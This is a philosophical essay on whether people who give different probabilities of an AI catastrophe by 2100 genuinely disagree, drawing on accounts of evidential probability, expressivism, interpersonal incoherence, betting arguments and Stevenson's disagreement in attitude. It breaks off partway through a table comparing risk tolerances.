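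These results should make us doubt any argument that starts from what everyone would say about the epidemic groups. But they don't settle what people would say about p(doom). Participants judged "could have" claims, not percentages, and Inspector B had proof, which neither the pessimist nor the optimist has. More importantly, Khoo and Phillips asked whether one claim must be *false*. Someone could answer no and still think the inspectors disagree, if people can disagree without saying incompatible things.

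### Credences as beliefs about evidential probability

The obvious way to resolve the puzzle about the pessimist and the optimist requires a quantity for them to have beliefs about. In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) propose evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. They hold that a credence just is a belief about evidential probability, so to have credence 0.20 in catastrophe is to believe that the evidential probability of catastrophe is 20%. The pessimist and the optimist would then have ordinary beliefs in different propositions, whereas on the more usual view they have attitudes of different strengths towards the same proposition.

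Evidential probability differs from both objective chance and anyone's credence. Suppose you know that someone has tossed a fair coin to choose between a double-headed and a double-tailed coin for a second toss, but you don't know the result. The objective chance that the second toss lands heads is already 0 or 1, and people might have any credence in heads. But the evidential probability of heads, which is its probability given what you know, is one half.

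One of Buchanan and Dogramaci's arguments starts from the claim that a person who says rain is very likely isn't asserting anything more strongly than a person who says it is unlikely. So the degree of likelihood must be part of what they assert. And if we trust someone who tells us that rain is likely, we believe what she said, so the degree of likelihood must also be part of what we believe.

If the pessimist and the optimist have the same evidence, both figures are claims about the probability of doom given that evidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci assume that a body of evidence never gives a proposition two different evidential probabilities, so at least one of the figures is false. If the pessimist and the optimist have different evidence, it is again hard to explain how they disagree. In an earlier version of the view, by Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson, each person's credence is a belief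 about the probability given her own evidence, so the pessimist's belief and the optimist's would be compatible.

Buchanan and Dogramaci avoid this by adopting MacFarlane's relativism. They borrow John Perry's distinction between what a belief is about and what it merely concerns. A child can believe that it is noon without having any thoughts about time zones, though the truth of her belief depends on one. Similarly, the pessimist's belief that the chance is 20% isn't about her evidence or anyone else's, though its truth depends on the evidence of whoever is assessing it. An assessor ought to call a claim about evidential probability true if and only if it matches the probability given the assessor's *own* total evidence. This gives the verdicts in the table of assessors above, where at least one of the two beliefs is false in every row.

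This restores the disagreement, but the repair seemed to promise a quantity like a hill's height, where which of two surveyors is right doesn't depend on who is checking. With evidential probability, the pessimist and the optimist should each call the other's figure false, and neither's evidence is privileged over the other's. Similarly, Robins should now call his old figure false if his present evidence supports the new one, even if the old one was perfectly rational when he gave it. The comparison with the surveyors holds only when the parties have the same evidence.

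The view also assumes that evidence supports a catastrophe to some definite degree. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow that evidence may not always do this. For example, someone might doubt that there is a precise probability of rain in Paris in exactly 100 years. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, it seems at least as hard to assign one. But Buchanan and Dogramaci point out that we can represent a probability as high without representing it as a particular number, just as a novelist can make Sherlock Holmes tall without giving his height. Perhaps the pessimist believes only that the chance of catastrophe is substantial, and says "20%" because people want a number. That belief would still conflict with the optimist's belief that the chance is tiny.

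Sarah Moss objects that people could disagree in credence without disagreeing about evidential probability. She imagines two demigods who believe exactly the same propositions, have the same evidence and agree about what credences it supports, but have different credences that it will rain. Similarly, two people could both say that the evidence supports a 5% credence in catastrophe, while one is 20% confident of it and the other 0.1%. They seem to disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that if a credence is a belief about chance, two people with different credences can't believe all the same propositions, and that Moss assumes without argument that they can. This defence is fair, but it will only persuade someone who already finds their view of credences plausible.

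In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) responds to a related objection. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the largest known prime number is 1 or 3. She knows how to calculate that digit from what she already knows, but she hasn't done it. It seems reasonable for her to be 50% confident that the package has arrived. Yet she doesn't believe the evidential probability is 50%, because she knows her evidence settles whether it has arrived. So her credence doesn't seem to be a belief about evidential probability.

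Buchanan and Dogramaci would say that the relevant probability really is middling in cases like this, because a thinker's total evidence includes facts about what she can and can't work out. Lennertz prefers to say that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50% without believing it. To accept a proposition is to rely on it for some purpose, as people rely on Newton's laws to calculate where a water balloon will land even though they know the laws aren't exactly true. He leaves open whether acceptance is itself a credence or only leads people to act as if they had one.

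Some p(doom) figures may be like Amy's. A forecaster might think that the existing research, properly understood, nearly settles whether humans could control a superhuman AI, and still say 20% because she can't tell which answer it supports. If she accepts 20% only for making decisions, it is harder to explain why her figure conflicts with the optimist's 0.1%. An engineer who uses Newton's laws for a balloon doesn't disagree with one who uses Einstein's for a satellite. Lennertz's way of saving the view could therefore worsen the problem of lost disagreement, which he treats as a separate challenge and isn't trying to solve.

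### Expressivism

On all these accounts, the pessimist's sentence is true or false, at least relative to some information. Expressivists about probability talk hold that it instead expresses her credence. Huw Price proposed an account of this kind in 1983, and Yalcin developed another in *Bayesian Expressivism* (2012).

Expressing a credence is different from reporting it. If the pessimist says, "I am 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe", she reports something about herself, and the optimist could deny it only by claiming to know her mind better than she does. If she says, "There is a 20% chance", she expresses that confidence without talking about herself, just as someone who says "It's raining" expresses a belief without mentioning it. This distinction is the main attraction of expressivism over the simplest contextualism. Expressivism also lets people state a p(doom) without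 assuming that an AI catastrophe has a probability for them to discover.

Buchanan and Dogramaci object that when someone says rain is likely, we can believe what she told us. This is hard to explain if she expressed a state of confidence and didn't assert that rain has some probability. They report that Yalcin thinks expressivists have no special problem here, because everyone has to explain how saying "Allan is in his office" expresses a belief, and he expects a similar explanation to work for credences. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that in the Allan case, at least, what the speaker says is also what she believes.

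Expressivists must also explain why one person can't coherently say both "20%" and "0.1%" about the same event. And if expressivism is true and the pessimist and the optimist do disagree, their disagreement must involve their credences.

### Disagreeing while saying compatible things

Non-expressivists can also locate the disagreement in the credences. Huvenes proposed in 2015 that people who make conflicting "might" claims may disagree because their credences differ, even if what they say is compatible and they have no conflicting outright beliefs. Suppose the pessimist's sentence is true because her information supports 0.20, and the optimist's is true because his supports 0.001. Their credences still differ, and those credences are about the catastrophe, not about anyone's information. Contextualists can therefore say that the people disagree even though their sentences are compatible.

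The proposal also gives contextualists a way to explain why the epidemic groups seem to disagree, even if the groups never talk to each other. Each group may be right about what its own evidence supports, but the first is fairly confident that the disease came from birds and the second isn't. A reader of both reports could be noticing that difference. Likewise, participants in Khoo and Phillips's experiment who denied that either inspector had to be wrong could still have said that the inspectors disagreed about Fat Tony.

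Corrections can work in a similar way. Eric Swanson has suggested that someone who says that something might be true is advising her audience to give it at least a certain credence. If we extend this to percentages, the pessimist is advising the optimist to have a credence of about 0.20, and when he says "no" he rejects the advice without accusing her of misreporting her evidence. Advice doesn't fit every case, since it is odd to advise people who know more than you do, and someone filling in an anonymous survey may not be advising anybody. But the survey respondent still has a credence, so her disagreement with another respondent doesn't depend on advice.

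Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne are reluctant to call a mere difference in credence a disagreement. They say it is more natural to speak of disagreement between beliefs, but they don't argue the point further. Huvenes replies that people rarely talk about their credences explicitly, so we shouldn't expect ordinary usage to tell us much. Huvenes adds that epistemologists who study disagreement between equally well-informed people often describe it as a difference in credences. People in the AI debate, unusually, do talk about their credences explicitly. It would be strange to say that Robins and Shapira had nothing to disagree about in their debate because neither of their figures was an outright belief.

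This reply would be more decisive if people with different p(doom) figures differed in nothing else. As Huvenes notes, it is hard in realistic cases to find two people with different credences in a proposition who don't also have different outright beliefs about related matters. For example, one forecaster may believe that current safety methods will fail with more capable systems, while the other believes they will work. If we feel sure that the two disagree, we may be responding to those beliefs rather than to the figures.

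## Testing whether one person could hold both credences

Nobody could coherently believe both that it is raining in Barcelona and that it isn't, so Frank couldn't take on Emily's belief without giving up his own. This suggests a test for disagreement. I disagree with someone's attitude if I couldn't coherently add it to my own without giving something up. Two attitudes are non-cotenable if one person couldn't coherently hold both. MacFarlane discusses the notion in chapter 6 of a later book, *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), and Wyatt's *How to Canberra-plan disagreement* applies it to preferences as well as beliefs.

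Coherent credences follow the rules of probability, so a person with coherent credences gives each proposition exactly one number. That person cannot give the same catastrophe both the pessimist's 0.20 and the optimist's 0.001. The pessimist and the optimist would each have to abandon their own credence to adopt the other's, so they disagree.

Marc and Lucy also disagree by this test, and so do the two epidemic groups, because it doesn't depend on what people believe outright or whether they have ever spoken. But the test doesn't count every difference between people as a disagreement. Schroeder (2011), in *attitudes and epistemics*, points out that someone can believe neither a proposition nor its negation because she lacks the concepts, has never considered the question, or has considered it and remains agnostic. Similarly, a person who has never thought about AI may have no credence in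 a catastrophe for the pessimist to disagree with.

### Ranges and related events

People often give a range instead of a number, as Hubinger did with his ">10%". Suppose Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 above 10%, Ben puts it below 1% and Carla puts it above 5%. Ben disagrees with both Ana and Carla, because no number below 1% is also above 5%. But Ana's and Carla's ranges don't conflict, because a credence of 15% would fit both. This pattern is normal, as in Wyatt's example where two people who think Elisabeth is the rightful heir to a throne disagree with someone who thinks Victoria is, but not with each other.

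Ana and Carla may still disagree, because compatible ranges only show that we haven't found a disagreement yet. If Ana's credence is 0.60 and Carla's is 0.06, they have both described their credences truthfully, but one person couldn't hold both credences.

The test is harder to apply if Ana and Carla have no exact credences. Suppose Carla's confidence is spread over the range from 0.05 to 0.20, and Ana's over the range from 0.10 to 0.30. Ana could narrow her range to the overlap, from 0.10 to 0.20. If an inexact credence only rules out the values outside its range, she would have added Carla's attitude to her own without giving anything up. But Carla may also hold that 0.06 is a reasonable value to keep open. Ana has ruled it out, so she couldn't adopt that part of Carla's attitude without changing her mind. Whether they disagree depends on what an inexact credence is, which philosophers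 haven't settled.

The test can also show that two people disagree when their probabilities are for different events. Suppose one person has credence 0.10 in human extinction by 2100 and another has credence 0.05 in extinction or permanent disempowerment. No coherent person could hold both credences, because extinction or disempowerment can't be less probable than extinction alone. If the figures were swapped, one person could hold both.

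Some conflicts appear only when three people's credences are combined. Ines has credence 0.5 that superhuman AI will arrive by 2100. Jonas has credence 0.5 that a catastrophe will happen by 2100 if superhuman AI arrives by then. Kofi has credence 0.1 that a catastrophe will happen by 2100. One person could coherently hold any two of these credences but not all three, because Ines's and Jonas's together imply that the probability of catastrophe is at least 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If these are their only relevant credences, comparing them in pairs reveals no disagreement, but a panel couldn't coherently adopt all three.

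### Why expressivists like the test

Expressivists think that stating a probability expresses a credence. They can test for disagreement by asking whether one person could coherently hold both the pessimist's credence and the optimist's. If nobody could, the two disagree, and the expressivist doesn't have to say that either has got a probability wrong.

She does have to explain why the two states exclude each other, and expressivists about morality have had trouble with the equivalent question. In the simplest version of their view, "cannibalism is wrong" expresses disapproval of cannibalism and "cannibalism is not wrong" expresses tolerance of it. Accepting both sentences is clearly inconsistent. But Mark Schroeder has argued, in a passage quoted in Pérez Carballo's *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality* (2019), that our good examples of inconsistent states of mind involve one attitude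 towards incompatible things, such as believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't. Disapproval and tolerance are two attitudes towards the same thing, so Schroeder thinks that calling them inconsistent assumes what the expressivist was supposed to explain.

Credences of 0.20 and 0.001 avoid the same problem because they are different amounts of a single attitude, and probability theory already describes which amounts fit together. This holds even though, on the usual view, they are also different attitudes towards one proposition. Probability theory wasn't invented to defend expressivism, and people who believe in probability facts use it too. It also handles negation. "The chance is 20%" rules out every probability function that doesn't give a catastrophe 0.20, and "the chance is not 20%" rules out all the others, so no function is compatible with both.

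The philosopher Allan Gibbard has given moral expressivists something similar. On his account, a complete norm classifies every possible action as required, forbidden or merely permitted. "Cannibalism is wrong" expresses acceptance of a set of norms that all forbid cannibalism, "cannibalism is not wrong" expresses acceptance of a set that all permit it, and no norm belongs to both sets. Critics reply that this doesn't explain why accepting both sets is inconsistent. The philosopher Jamie Dreier worries that the ordinary notion of disagreement that expressivists rely on may presuppose that moral sentences express real propositions.

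Pérez Carballo argues that if this is a problem, it is a problem for everyone. People who think that moral sentences describe facts also have to explain why it is inconsistent to believe two incompatible propositions. The incompatibility isn't enough, because someone can consistently think both rain and a dry day somewhat likely. Schroeder makes a related point about supposing. A person can rationally suppose for the sake of argument that a proposition is true and also suppose that it is false, so whatever stops us from believing both must be a feature of belief in particular. The same goes for credence. A forecaster can run one scenario supposing that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and another supposing that it is 0.1% without contradicting herself.

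So expressivists about probability start with an advantage, but it is easy to exaggerate. They also need to explain longer sentences, such as "If there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, governments should act." Someone can say this without having a credence of 0.20, so the part about 20% can't be expressing one. This is the Frege-Geach problem, and Schroeder concludes that expressivists about words like "probably" need the same general solution to it as other expressivists. Their explanation of why "20%" conflicts with "0.1%" doesn't provide that solution.

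### The middleman

Betting explains more concretely why one person shouldn't have both credences. Say a ticket pays 1 if there is an AI catastrophe by 2100 and nothing otherwise. If the pessimist and the optimist care only about their average winnings, the pessimist will think 0.20 is a fair price for it and the optimist will think 0.001 is. A middleman buys the ticket from the optimist for 0.001 and sells it to the pessimist for 0.20. The optimist will then owe 1 if the catastrophe happens. Their gains and losses are as follows.

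| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | −0.999 | +0.001 |
| Pessimist | +0.800 | −0.200 |
| Middleman | +0.199 | +0.199 |

Whatever happens, the middleman gains 0.199 and the pessimist and optimist together lose that amount. If they would rather not trade at merely fair prices, the middleman can offer the optimist 0.002 and charge the pessimist 0.19. Both then expect to profit, and the middleman still makes 0.188.

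If one person had both credences, she would sell the ticket for 0.001 and buy it back for 0.20. She would be sure to lose 0.199, and she could work this out before trading. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The sure loss shows that her credences imply conflicting values for the same ticket, which would be a problem even if she never met a bookmaker.

The prices people accept in real bets may be far from their credences, because money would be worth less after most catastrophes and nobody could collect after human extinction. Suppose the pessimist thinks that a pound would be worth a tenth as much to her after a catastrophe. Her fair price for a doom ticket then falls from 0.20 to about 0.024, although she is as worried as before. A low price for doom tickets would therefore be poor evidence that buyers think doom unlikely. The example avoids this problem because we can stipulate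 that money keeps its value.

I don't think the sure loss shows that either of them has made a mistake. Neither has taken a bet that must lose. The pessimist paid a price that was fair by her own credence, and the optimist received one that was fair by his. The sure loss appears only when we add their accounts together, and nobody owns the combined account. If one shop sells a kettle for £20 and another buys the same kettle for £30, a passer-by can make £10, but we can't tell from this which shop has the wrong price.

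Because they disagree, the pessimist and the optimist could also trade directly, without the middleman. At a price of 0.10, she would expect to gain 0.10 and he would expect to gain 0.099.

It would be different if the pessimist and the optimist did own the combined account. An insurance company that let one office sell doom tickets at 0.001 and another buy them at 0.20 would be giving money away, so its managers would have good reason to set a single price. But any single price would stop the loss, including 0.05 and 0.90, so the need for a common price doesn't show which office was wrong, or that either was.

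If being jointly exploitable were a fault in each person, everyone would have to match everyone else's credences, whatever evidence they had. The pessimist could become less rational just because a stranger changed his mind. Coherence applies to one person's attitudes, and the pessimist and the optimist are each coherent.

### Small gaps, old figures and missing evidence

No probability function assigns both 0.25 and 0.26 to the same proposition, so by this test people with those credences disagree, just as the pessimist and the optimist do. The test seems too strict if, as Palmira holds, with a gap this small it is permissible to say either that they disagree or that they don't. One could reply that they do disagree, but so slightly that nobody would bother to mention it. Yalland thinks such a case may be closer to agreement.

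I find it more plausible that hardly anyone has a credence as exact as 0.25. If "25%" means something between 20% and 30%, and "26%" means much the same, the two states overlap and may not conflict under the test. Palmira notes that one can construct similar cases with inexact credences, so this doesn't remove every borderline case. But the pessimist and the optimist are not a borderline case. Even if her 0.20 covers everything down to 0.10 and his 0.001 covers everything up to 0.01, the two ranges don't overlap. The test gives only a yes or no, so it can't measure how much people disagree.

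The test also implies that people who change their minds disagree with their earlier selves. Robins couldn't coherently hold both his old figure of 3.38 per cent and his new one of 17.42 per cent. This seems right. MacFarlane likewise says that he disagrees with his ten-year-old self, who used to call fish sticks delicious.

But the change could be coherent. Suppose that when Robins's credence was 0.0338, he found evidence that was six times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, he should then have moved to about 0.17. He could even have planned this in advance, because one person can have credence 0.0338 in a catastrophe and, at the same time, credence 0.17 in a catastrophe *given* that evidence. His old and new credences conflict, but the same policy for responding to evidence could have produced both.

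The same can happen when one person knows less than another. In *Subjective Disagreement*, Beddor describes a lieutenant who has seen only the first results from a crime scene and believes that the butler might be guilty. A detective has checked the butler's alibi and thinks there is no chance he did it. Nobody could give the butler's guilt both a zero and a nonzero probability, so the two disagree by this test, even if the lieutenant has reasoned perfectly from what she knows and would agree with the detective as soon as she heard about the alibi.

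Most people whose figures are as far apart as 0.001 and 0.20 probably also differ in how they interpret the evidence they share, so they would still disagree if they had read the same things. For the optimist to be like the lieutenant, and move from 0.001 to 0.20 just by reading what the pessimist has read, her extra evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. Evidence that strong is rare, and other people in the field would probably have heard of it.

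The lieutenant's case also raises the question of whether disagreement always runs both ways. She can accept what the detective says by learning something new, but the detective can't go back to "might" without forgetting about the alibi. In *Dynamic Might and Symmetric Disagreement*, Skeels reports that Lennertz has defended the possibility of one-way disagreement over "might". Skeels avoids it by appealing to incoherence, which depends on whether anyone could hold both attitudes at once rather than on whether someone could pass from one to the other. Nobody could hold both at once, whichever came first, so the disagreement between the lieutenant and the detective runs equally in both directions.

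### Disagreement as interpersonal incoherence

In *Disagreement as Interpersonal Incoherence* (2019), Alex Worsnip turns the test into a general account of disagreement. He distinguishes a narrow sense of the word, in which people disagree only if they believe inconsistent propositions, from a wide sense that also covers disagreements in credence and about what to do. On his view, roughly, two people disagree in the wide sense if and only if it would be incoherent for one person to hold both their attitudes. The pessimist and the optimist therefore disagree in the wide sense, even if they don't believe inconsistent propositions.

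People outside philosophy also use "disagreement" in the wide sense. *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* (2023) reports two preregistered studies of a case in which two people's intentions clashed but their beliefs didn't. English speakers tended to call it a disagreement.

Intentions also provide the most obvious counterexamples to the account. In a case adapted from Beddor, Ava intends to sit in the front of a taxi and Bert intends to sit in the back. One person who intended to do both would be incoherent, but Ava and Bert need not disagree.

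Wyatt offers a solution, using the example of two diners choosing between kimchi and natto, a dish of fermented soybeans. One prefers that *she* eat natto, and the other prefers that *he* eat kimchi. Either diner could coherently have both preferences, because they are about what different people eat. In the same way, Ava could intend to sit in the front and also intend that Bert sit in the back. Their intentions are therefore cotenable when described in full, and the account gives the right answer.

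But Wyatt thinks that the diners do disagree about which dish tastes better. He proposes a different test for taste, in which we ignore whose eating each preference is about and check whether one person could coherently have both preferences about her own eating. Nobody could coherently prefer eating natto to eating kimchi and also prefer the reverse. If we used this test for intentions, however, Ava and Bert would again count as disagreeing about the taxi. It isn't obvious how to choose between the tests without first deciding which cases are disagreements.

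Two people can state different p(doom) figures without disagreeing if each figure is about the person who states it. A woman of 90 might have credence 0.001 that AI will kill her, and a man of 20 might have credence 0.10 that AI will kill him. They needn't disagree, since she could adopt his credence about him and keep her own about herself. The pessimist and the optimist can't avoid a conflict this way, because both of their credences are about whether there will be an AI catastrophe by 2100. They also live in the same world, unlike Jane and June in the Mars case, who don't seem to disagree even though one person couldn't hold both of their credences.

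One person can have both credences, but having both is incoherent. For example, a researcher might write 20% on a survey but decide where to work and how much to save as though the figure were 0.1%. It would be natural to say that she is in two minds, and when she notices, she will feel that she has to give up one of the figures. One might still doubt that non-cotenability explains anything, since nobody can weigh both 60 and 80 kilograms, yet people of those weights don't disagree. If credences are amounts of confidence, perhaps the pessimist and the optimist simply have different amounts. But having both weights is impossible, rather than incoherent.

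Worsnip's account of incoherence gives this feeling a central place. In *What is (In)coherence?*, he proposes that attitudes are incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them together is disposed, under full transparency, to give up at least one. The researcher has this disposition once she sees clearly what her credences are. Fink, in *What (in)coherence is not*, objects that the proposal can't be used to assess every combination of attitudes, and that it implies someone could be incoherent merely by having a single attitude. If Fink is right, Worsnip's account of disagreement needs a better account of incoherence. Holding credences of 0.20 and 0.001 together would probably still count as incoherent, because any plausible replacement would have to classify that combination the same way.

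Bex-Priestley and Shemmer's *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* offers a rival account that doesn't rely on imagining the two people as one. It holds that people disagree if and only if their attitudes differ in a way that, in light of a project they share, gives at least one of them a reason to think differently. This handles the taxi case well, since sharing a ride gives neither Ava nor Bert a reason to want the other's seat. It also works well for a pessimist and an optimist who have to write a safety policy together. Its implications are less clear for two survey respondents who have never heard of each other. If trying to forecast AI accurately counts as a shared project, nearly everyone with a p(doom) has one. If it doesn't, the respondents don't disagree until they have something to do together, which seems too late. Under non-cotenability they disagree from the start, but only because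 neither respondent needs to have a reason to think differently.

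## Testing for a conflict of attitude rather than belief

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) thought that people can disagree because they want different things, even if they believe the same things. In one of his examples, John wants to play football and his mother doesn't want him to. John agrees with her about the dangers, but they still disagree about whether he should play. Some disputes about AI risk may be like this, in which case comparing people's credences would miss what they disagree about.

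### Stevenson's two definitions

Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains, people disagree in belief if their beliefs can't all be true and someone is unwilling to leave the difference unresolved. For example, Smith believes that his and Jones's anniversary is in June, and Jones believes it is in July. They disagree in Stevenson's sense only if at least one of them wants to settle the matter, perhaps to celebrate on the right day. If they both stop caring, the disagreement ends, although at least one of them is still wrong.

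Two people disagree in attitude when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, just as they disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true. An attitude here is a state of being for or against something, such as a desire, plan or intention. Suppose two people want to dine together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. No restaurant can satisfy them both. Their disagreement will end when they want to go to the same place.

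Yalland quotes two versions of the definition. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), people disagree in attitude when they have opposed attitudes to the same thing and at least one has "a motive for altering or calling into question the attitude of the other". In a 1948 essay, one person has a favourable attitude to something, the other has an unfavourable or less favourable one, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged. The later version requires both people to be discontented with the other's attitude, but neither has to be against the thing, since one can simply be less keen on it.

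Many disputes involve both beliefs and attitudes. In Stevenson's example, a union wants higher wages and a company opposes them. They may also disagree about the cost of living or the company's earnings. Agreeing on those figures might not end the dispute, because the company might still not want to pay. But agreeing on a raise would end it, even if they never agreed about the cost of living. Stevenson therefore held that a clash of attitudes is what makes a dispute moral.

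Disagreement in attitude differs from disagreement *about* attitudes. If the union thinks the company's chairman secretly favours a raise and he denies it, they have conflicting beliefs about his state of mind. Likewise, someone who says the pessimist doesn't really believe her own 20% disagrees with her about her psychology, and may have no view about AI.

Stevenson's requirement that someone be unwilling to leave the difference alone is hard to defend. The philosopher Michael Ridge changes the restaurant example so that the diners hate each other. Each expects to get his way and looks forward to the other's misery, so neither wants the other to change his mind. They still seem to disagree about where to eat. Ridge contrasts Stevenson's own account with a "Stevensonian" one, which drops the requirement and counts two attitudes as a disagreement whenever they can't both be satisfied. The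 revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Stevenson may have accepted the Stevensonian account all along. On this reading, he added the requirement because he was interested in disagreement as an activity, and people rarely argue unless one of them wants to change something.

But the Stevensonian account may count too many conflicts as disagreements. Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, describes two people who each want to buy the same apartment. Only one can have it, but neither would object if the owner sold it to the other. Their desires clash, but it isn't clear that they disagree about anything. Adding a requirement that each would prefer the other not to want the apartment doesn't help, since that is probably true of most rival buyers. Requiring them to try to change each other's minds would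 exclude the apartment case, but it would also exclude people who disagree and keep quiet about it.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn has an example that fits AI risk better. If you allow smoking in your house and I forbid it in mine, we needn't disagree. But if a husband wants to allow smoking in the house he shares with his wife and she wants to forbid it, they disagree, because only one rule can apply. People with different attitudes to AI risk are more like the couple, since nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe.

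### Why a credence fits neither definition

The pessimist's credence of 0.20 is neither true nor false, unless credences are beliefs about evidential probability, as Buchanan and Dogramaci propose. What happens by 2100 will make the claim that there will be a catastrophe true or false, but it won't make the credence true or false. An expressivist doesn't think the credence is a belief about a probability, so she can't use Stevenson's definition of disagreement in belief.

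A credence is not for or against anything either. If someone wants it to rain, rain will satisfy her desire. Nothing would satisfy a credence of 0.20 in that way, because having some confidence that a catastrophe will happen isn't a way of wanting one. The pessimist and the optimist presumably both want a century without a catastrophe, so they agree in attitude about the event that their credences concern.

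Stevenson uses "less favourable" to describe attitudes to how things should be. The optimist is less inclined than the pessimist to think that a catastrophe will happen, but this is a difference in prediction, so it doesn't make the optimist's attitude to catastrophe less favourable in Stevenson's sense. Similarly, a doctor can become more confident that her patient will die without becoming more favourable to his death.

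To apply Stevenson's idea, we need to find something that the pessimist is for and the optimist is against, and that is connected with their credences. It could be what they want other people to believe, what they would advise people to believe, or how they plan to act.

### Wanting others to share a credence

People who publish a p(doom) often want others to take it seriously. Suppose the pessimist wants everyone to have credence 0.20 in a catastrophe, and the optimist wants everyone to have credence 0.001. They can't both get what they want, and each has a motive to change the other's mind, so they disagree in attitude by both of Stevenson's definitions. This would explain why people bother to argue about p(doom) and sometimes get angry.

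But people can want others to believe something they don't believe themselves. The pessimist might want the public to say 5%, because she fears that 20% would cause panic. The optimist might also want the public to say 5%, because he thinks a little worry would encourage sensible precautions. They would then want the same thing, although their credences haven't changed. Two people with the same credence of 0.20 could also clash, if one wants to frighten the public with a figure of 50% and the other doesn't.

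People who have made the same decision can still want to change each other's minds. Yalland discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If both decide to betray, each would like the other to change his mind and stay silent, but Yalland thinks their position is closer to agreement than to disagreement.

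The pessimist usually wants the optimist to raise his credence because she already thinks it is too low. It would be odd to say that their disagreement consists in this wish, since she has it only because they disagree. And two survey respondents who have never heard of each other may have no wishes about what anyone else believes.

### Advice about what to believe

Swanson suggests that people who say "might" are giving doxastic advice, which is advice about what to believe. This connects attitudes with credences more closely, because someone who honestly advises others to have a credence of 0.20 will normally have that credence herself. But many people with a p(doom) never advise anyone. The linguist Paul Portner also worries that the suggestion is incomplete without a theory of what giving advice is.

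Ridge avoids the problem of people who give no advice by asking what they *would* advise. On his account, which Yalland reports, two people disagree in prescription if they would advise someone to do incompatible things in the same circumstances, supposing they were honest, fully candid and not hypocritical. A candid adviser mentions everything relevant to the decision, and an adviser who isn't hypocritical would follow her own advice in those circumstances. Neither person needs to want to change anyone's mind, so strangers can disagree in prescription.

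Ridge applies the account to beliefs as well as actions, because we can advise someone to believe something, often just by asserting it. We can't advise someone to perceive or fantasise something in the same way. Ridge takes this to explain why people with incompatible beliefs disagree but people with incompatible fantasies don't.

If a government minister asked the pessimist and the optimist how likely a catastrophe is, and both answered honestly, the pessimist would recommend a credence of 0.20 and the optimist 0.001. The minister couldn't coherently follow both recommendations, so the two disagree in prescription even if no minister ever asks. Although Yalland objects that Ridge's account tells us little about people who are dishonest or not candid, it seems to deal well with a company spokesman who says 0.001 in public but privately has credence 0.20. If he were honest, he would give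 the same advice as the pessimist, so he doesn't disagree with her about the risk.

This account stays close to the credences, but it relies on non-cotenability. The minister can't follow both recommendations because nobody could coherently hold both credences. That is already enough to say that the pessimist and the optimist disagree, so it is unclear what the advice adds.

Advice also depends on what the person receiving it knows. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist differ only because the pessimist has read a report that the optimist hasn't. They might both say that anyone who has read the report should have credence 0.20 and that anyone who hasn't should have 0.001. If the "circumstances" in Ridge's account include the minister's evidence, they would give the same advice whether or not the minister had read the report, even though their own credences differ. To count as disagreeing,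 they must each advise the minister from their own evidence.

### Plans for acting on a credence

Gibbard explains disagreement in terms of plans for situations people might be in. A plan permits some of the available options and rules out others. Two people disagree, roughly, if they plan to act in incompatible ways in the same situation.

Yalland objects that different plans often involve no disagreement, as when one friend plans to go shopping on Friday and another to work in a café. Gibbard could reply that the friends are in different situations, because only one has work to finish. On his account, two football teams agree that winning is the thing to try to do, even though they can't both win. Similarly, a researcher who plans to stay at an AI company and a campaigner who plans to picket it needn't disagree, since each might plan to do what the other is doing if she were in the other's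 position. Against this, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer imagine a player who wants the opposing team to win and so plans to lose. They find it odd to say that she disagrees with the other players just because their plans differ.

The pessimist and the optimist may well have different plans for the same situation. Suppose an AI catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value, and a safety measure that uses up 1 unit would eliminate the risk. Without the measure, the pessimist's expected loss is 0.20 × 100, or 20 units, so she plans to adopt it. The optimist's is 0.001 × 100, or 0.1 units, so he plans not to.

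But if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, the optimist's expected loss is 10 units, so he also plans to pay. Neither person's credence has changed, but their plans no longer conflict. A defender of Gibbard can reply that we should compare their plans for every situation they might face, including ones that will never arise. At a price of 0.10, for example, the pessimist would plan to buy a doom ticket and the optimist would plan to sell one, provided that money kept its value. Two people who value the outcomes in the same way but have different credences will always differ over some possible bet.

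If two people value the outcomes differently, even a complete set of their betting plans may not reveal their credences. We saw that a pessimist who thinks a pound would be worth a tenth as much to her after a catastrophe should pay about 0.024 for a doom ticket. Someone with credence 0.024 who expects money to keep its value should pay the same. The two would plan to accept and refuse the same small bets on a catastrophe, even though the pessimist thinks it about eight times as likely. Stevenson makes a similar point about a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. The expert may believe the move is strong, or he may know it is weak and want to be kind.

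Gibbard's account does explain why people care about differences in p(doom). He thinks we should treat differences in plans as disagreements because we are social beings who rely on each other's thinking. Few people have time to study AI risk, so many will let someone else's forecast affect what they do. But plans depend on what people value as well as what they think likely, so a conflict between plans needn't be a conflict between credences.

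### Same risk, different tolerance

Two people who give the same p(doom) figure can still be in conflict, because their plans also depend on how much risk they will accept. For example, Leila and Greg both think there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if companies continue to develop more powerful systems. Leila thinks development should continue only if the risk is no higher than 1%. Greg would accept up to 15%, because he expects AI to cure many diseases. So Leila wants development to stop, and Greg wants it to continue.

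A person's tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe at which she would still want development to continue. The table compares Leila and Greg with three other pairs.

| | Same tolerance | Different tolerance |
|---|---|---|
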